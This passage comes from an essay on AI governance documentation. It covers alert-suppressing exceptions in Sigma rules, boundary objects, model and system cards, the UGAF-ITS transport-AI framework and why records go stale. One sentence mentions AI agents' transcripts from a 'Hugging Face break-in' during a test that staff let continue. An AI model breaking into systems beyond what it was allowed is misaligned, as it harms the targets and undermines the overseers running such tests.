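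This can happen without anyone cheating. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks on computers. Maintainers added exceptions to the rules 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of the exceptions were still in force after three years. Each may have been sensible when it was added. They suggest that exceptions survive because people review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exception prevents the alert that would prompt a review. They did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that exceptions lasted about as long on rules that were the only protection against a particular attack technique as on other rules.

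The objection is a good reason not to judge a monitor by its alerts alone. In the example, someone could check a random 50 of the 304 silenced alerts every day, which would find at least one of the four real ones on about half of days, and almost certainly within a week. Checking 50 random actions from the whole day would be nearly useless because violations are so rare.

The company can also plant harmless test violations and report both how many the monitor catches and what share of all alerts are real. Silencing the equipment alerts would then raise the share of real alerts but lower the number of test violations caught, as long as some of those violations involve computer equipment. Someone outside the team should write the test violations, since engineers who know them could adjust the monitor to catch only those. Each exception could also have an expiry date, so that its owner would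 have to justify it again.

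## Shared documentation for engineers and auditors

An engineer who silences equipment alerts can leave a note with the reason and an expiry date. The next engineer on call reads it to find out why the alerts are off, and an auditor reads it to find out who accepted the risk of missing a violation. Both can use the note without agreeing on how serious a violation would be. Sociologists call a record like this a boundary object. Shared records could narrow the gap between governance requirements and engineering if they stay accurate, but they often become inaccurate because the people who write them never need them.

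### Cooperation without agreement

Star and Griesemer (1989) introduced the term "boundary object" in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, a study of a zoology museum at the University of California, Berkeley. The museum's first director, Joseph Grinnell, studied how the environment shapes evolution. He depended on amateur collectors, hired field hands, university administrators and a wealthy patron, all of whom had their own reasons for taking part. The collectors got precise instructions for collecting and describing animals, so their specimens were useful for research whether or not they cared about the theory.

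Star and Griesemer define a boundary object as something flexible enough to meet each group's needs, yet "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". The groups share a loose version and add detail for their own work. One type is the standardised form, which resembles a model card. Another is the repository, an ordered collection from which people take what they need, much like an audit file. An architecture diagram comes close to a third, the ideal type, which is a simplified picture that leaves out local detail. The last type is a shared outline that each group fills in differently, and an engineer and a lawyer who both talk about "the system" may share only this outline.

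In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, Star later objected that many people had reduced the idea of a boundary object to flexible interpretation. The idea also involves the groups' working needs and how they move back and forth between the loose shared version and their own detailed ones. By that standard, a PDF that engineers write once for an auditor and never open again is hardly a boundary object.

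### What the cards leave out

A model card describes a trained model's intended use, test data, performance and known limitations. A system card covers the risks and safeguards of the whole product. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues that companies need both, because they have to judge a model's risks in the system where they use it. For the online shop's assistant, a model card could report how readily the model repeats memorised addresses, but only a system card would explain whether the lookup service accepts what a customer types without checking it. *Policy Cards* (2025) adds that both cards mostly describe how a developer trained or tested a model or system, and don't set binding rules for its behaviour.

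Cards can work as shared records. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (2025) describes how Fontys ICT, part of a university, uses them to handle requests for access to models. The user consults the card to choose a model, and the governance team consults the same card to assess the request.

*Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 proposals for documenting AI. Of the attention these proposals gave to particular audiences, 61% went to developers and 13% to compliance officers. Yet most regulatory audits of AI use documentation as their main evidence, according to *PASTA* (2026), so auditors often rely on documents that engineers wrote for other engineers.

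*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten published model cards with 26 guidelines on AI ethics. All ten covered the quality of the training or test data, process and results. None explained how the developer protects the model from outside attacks or protects the privacy of people in the data. Earlier studies had singled out five of the ten as good examples, so a typical card is unlikely to be better.

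### Three frameworks and twelve controls

*UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) goes further by trying to design records that several groups need. The scheme covers AI in transport systems, where vehicles, roadside equipment and cloud services often belong to different organisations. If a smart junction fails to detect a pedestrian, the car manufacturer might blame the roadside data, the roadside vendor a model update from the cloud, and the cloud operator the roadside configuration. None of them has the complete record, even if each has its own paperwork in order.

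Butt and colleagues started with 154 obligations: 55 from ISO/IEC 42001, 37 from the EU AI Act and 62 from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. They compared them in pairs with three tests:

- **Intent:** do both obligations require the same action on the same thing, such as a dataset? If not, they stay separate.
- **Evidence:** would one record satisfy an assessor for either obligation? If not, the merged control needs more than one record.
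- **Strictness:** does meeting one obligation always mean meeting the other? If so, the stricter one sets the control. If neither includes the other, the control has to meet both.

For example, the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 both require organisations to manage the quality of their data. The Act is more detailed, so the control follows its requirements. Checking the same data for bias is a separate task, so it gets its own control, although one report can provide evidence for both. Each merged control links to the original clauses, so an auditor can still look up what each framework requires. This partly answers Dhiman's objection that crosswalks make different obligations look interchangeable.

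The result is 12 controls. Butt and colleagues assign each to the places where someone can enforce it and observe the evidence:

| Place | Typical owner | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Manufacturer | Human oversight, manual override, accuracy, robustness and security |
| Roadside | Road authority and its contractor | Data quality, bias, information about capabilities and limits, incident response |
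| Cloud | Transport authority or cloud operator | Risk assessment, risk treatment, technical documentation, supplier assessment |

Several controls apply in more than one place. Incident response, for example, begins at the roadside and continues in the cloud, while a driver's override has to work in the vehicle.

Butt and colleagues record legal responsibility for a control separately from its location, because one doesn't determine the other. If a transport authority retrains a supplier's model on local traffic data, the authority may become the model's provider under the AI Act, even though the model still runs on the same roadside computer. When the roadside contractor produces the data quality report but the authority is legally responsible for it, the contractor has a duty to deliver the report and the authority has a duty to accept it, and a contract has to connect these duties. If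 a supplier delivers a model and operates nothing, the scheme can only flag that the supplier's responsibility is unclear.

### One incident, several controls

Suppose the AI at a junction starts to report pedestrians who aren't there. Under UGAF-ITS, the staff would create or update these records:

| Record | What it contains | Control it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Roadside decision log | The false detections, the configuration at the time, and data quality figures | Incident response |
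| Signed summary for the cloud team | The main facts and digital fingerprints of the local records | Incident response |
| Incident ticket | Severity, similar reports from other junctions, the chosen fix | Incident response |
| Risk register and treatment log | The changed risk and the decision about it | Risk assessment, risk treatment |
| Model change notice | The reason for the update, the evidence, and the conditions for rolling it out or back | Technical documentation |
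| Monitoring report | Whether the false detections have stopped | Accuracy, incident response |

An engineer can use the decision log to look for a badly calibrated camera, and an auditor can use it to check whether the company detected and escalated the problem. The raw recordings stay at the roadside, and their fingerprints let the cloud team check later whether anyone has altered them, so the contractor doesn't have to hand over all its data.

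Without shared records, a company might describe the incident separately in its audit trail for ISO/IEC 42001, its technical documentation for the AI Act, and an incident log for NIST's framework. The three accounts could easily contradict each other. UGAF-ITS keeps one set of records with links to all three frameworks.

### What the validation covered

Butt and colleagues wrote software that follows every link from obligation to control to record and back, and it found no broken links. They also applied the scheme to four imaginary deployments, from a city junction with 12 AI components and three owners to a rural one with two components and one owner. No operator supplied data for these examples or reviewed them.

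In the deployments with all three places, 20 records replaced 37 documents, a reduction of 46%. At the rural junction, 12 replaced 16. The reduction depends on how many documents a company would otherwise write. Butt and colleagues estimated the figure of 37 themselves; the reduction would be 39% with 33 documents and 51% with 41. They publish their full list, so a company can replace it with its own.

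Butt and colleagues linked 16 of the 20 records to all three frameworks, but no auditor has accepted one of these records as evidence for all three. Independent experts haven't checked the links either, although the team plans to have two practitioners classify 30 of the obligations.

Some of the catalogue's references to ISO/IEC 42001 are probably wrong. Butt and colleagues write that the standard groups its annex of controls into nine areas, but their catalogue cites controls from twelve. The software can't detect such errors because it only follows the references it was given. The team also tried merging the obligations into eight controls, which didn't worsen the scheme's structural results. It kept 12 controls because some of the merged activities happen at different stages and may have different owners.

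UGAF-ITS is a detailed proposal for who should keep which record, and Butt and colleagues do not present it as proof of compliance. No one yet knows whether three companies in a dispute would exchange the records.

### Does documentation change what people do?

*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies. It identifies many plausible ways for documents to help, such as warning later users about risks or getting teams to talk, but finds little direct evidence of better outcomes. In one study it describes, practitioners who had documentation about a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting, though those without it often raised similar concerns once the researcher asked. Both groups struggled to decide what to do about the concerns.

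A single document may also be unclear to some of its readers. In another study in the review, many non-technical participants couldn't identify a model's basic purpose from its documentation. A study of medical datasets was more encouraging. Machine-learning experts concentrated on what the dataset contained, while healthcare experts looked at how doctors had made the diagnoses, so each group could spot problems that the other might miss.

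Newer work mostly measures the quality of documents. Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026), in *A-SAW*, examined 45 architecture documents at a large industrial software organisation. The 19 that staff had written before the organisation introduced new tools scored 58% on average, and the worst scored 16%. They scored 83% for depth of content, but only 38% for links to requirements and 41% for a traceable record of decisions, both of which an auditor would need.

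Klatt and colleagues then had an AI agent write new versions of 13 documents from the organisation's existing files. The new versions scored 89% on average, and the median improvement over the originals was 19 points. The improvement can't all be attributed to the agent, because it also had better templates, a shared list of component names and more background material. A language model from the same family as the agent's models assigned all the scores, and the new documents were labelled as AI-generated. The scores also measure structure, so a well-organised description of a bad design could score very highly.

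None of the 13 practitioners who tried the agent trusted its diagrams unconditionally, and 11 rejected the use of documents that no person had reviewed. Nine found or suspected at least one error, and one draft described the wrong component. The other four had neither the time nor the knowledge of the feature to check properly. One participant worried that people would skip the review because the documents looked polished.

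The evaluation of TERE4AI, which reads a project's documentation but not its code, gives a better idea of what an outsider can do with existing documents. Most of the five experts accepted all 15 facts that the tool extracted for the two open-source systems, so the documents were reliable but incomplete. Three of the experts considered the medical imaging tool high-risk, one thought the AI Act prohibited it, and one couldn't tell. Two commented that the documentation alone didn't support the rule that had determined TERE4AI's answer.

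The experts rated 18 requirements for the résumé-ranking tool. Five of these name particular code files, but none of the experts opened the code, so they could judge whether a requirement matched the law but not whether it matched the software. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues also chose systems whose files state the facts that decide the risk level. Only ten of the 128 projects they considered met all their selection criteria, so other projects may well be harder to assess.

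Neither of these newer studies measured whether better documents led to safer systems.

### Why documents go out of date

Winecoff and Bogen distinguish the people who produce documentation from the people who use it. When these are different people, the producers do work that benefits others instead of themselves. Documentation also tends to count for less in promotions than building the product. Under time pressure, people leave questions blank or copy text from another system's documents. Similarly, the start-up's developers saw little use for their architecture diagrams beyond compliance.

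Staff at Klatt and colleagues' organisation said that experienced architects could write the first version of a document but routinely put off updating it. They also said that people decided whether to trust a document by its age and author, which was little help to newcomers, who didn't know the authors.

Small omissions add up quickly. Suppose engineers update a system every week, and each update makes 2% of the still-correct statements in its documentation false. After a year without revisions, the share that is still true is

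0.98⁵² ≈ 35%

An auditor can't tell which 35%. Engineers may not notice the problem, because they look at the code when they need an answer.

### Logs, version history and signatures

The most obvious remedy is to generate records automatically. Arnold and colleagues found that people had to fill in 78% of the documentation formats by hand, while only 7% needed little or no human work. Records generated from logs and code stay current as the system changes, and engineers already use many of them. An earlier tool by two of the people behind UGAF-ITS checks governance rules at five points in the development process and produces signed evidence as it does so. It is designed for a process controlled by one organisation, which is rarely the case at a junction.

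Automatic records show what happened but often not why. A log may show that an operator lowered the threshold for detecting pedestrians from 0.8 to 0.7 at 14:10. It doesn't show whether the operator had accepted more false alarms to miss fewer people, or had mistyped the number. The agents' transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in can't show why OpenAI's staff had let the June test continue. Winecoff and Bogen point out that the reasons for decisions are hard to record automatically and often crucial for judging harm. People have to update these reasons by hand, so they are also the part of the documentation most likely to go out of date.

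An AI agent can fill in a reason for a design decision, but it may not be the architects' real reason. Klatt and colleagues' template requires at least one rejected alternative for every decision, with an explanation. Twelve of the 13 AI-written documents got full marks for this, which shows that they included explanations but not that the architects had those reasons in mind.

It is safer to ask people for their reason when they make the decision. The change notice in UGAF-ITS includes a reason, and a company could have its software block an update until someone has written one. People may still type "approved as discussed", so a reviewer has to be willing to reject that.

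Version control stores every change to a document with its date and author. Readers can see whether a document is older than the software it describes, and an investigator can recover the version that was current on the day of an incident. But version control doesn't detect when a sentence becomes false. In Klatt and colleagues' study, 13 documents from a period when some authors had begun to keep diagrams as text under version control averaged 63%, only five points more than the older ones. This is weak evidence because authors used the tools in different ways, but it suggests that better storage alone doesn't help much.

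If a document in a shared folder has a named owner, there is someone to ask for corrections. Klatt and colleagues require a person to sign every AI-written draft and so take responsibility for it. The signature means little if the owner hasn't done any of the thinking. One participant felt no ownership because "there was no input from my side". Another estimated that reading, understanding and correcting a draft would take at least a day, so if a company allows half an hour, the owner will sign without doing that review.

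These remedies work best together. Software can record the configuration and test results, version control can tie them to a release, and the owner can write the few sentences that explain why the company accepted a risk. The owner is more likely to keep those sentences up to date if engineers need them too. For example, the engineer on duty needs the conditions for rolling back an update when the system at the junction starts detecting pedestrians who aren't there, and an auditor can use the same conditions to see how much risk the company accepted.
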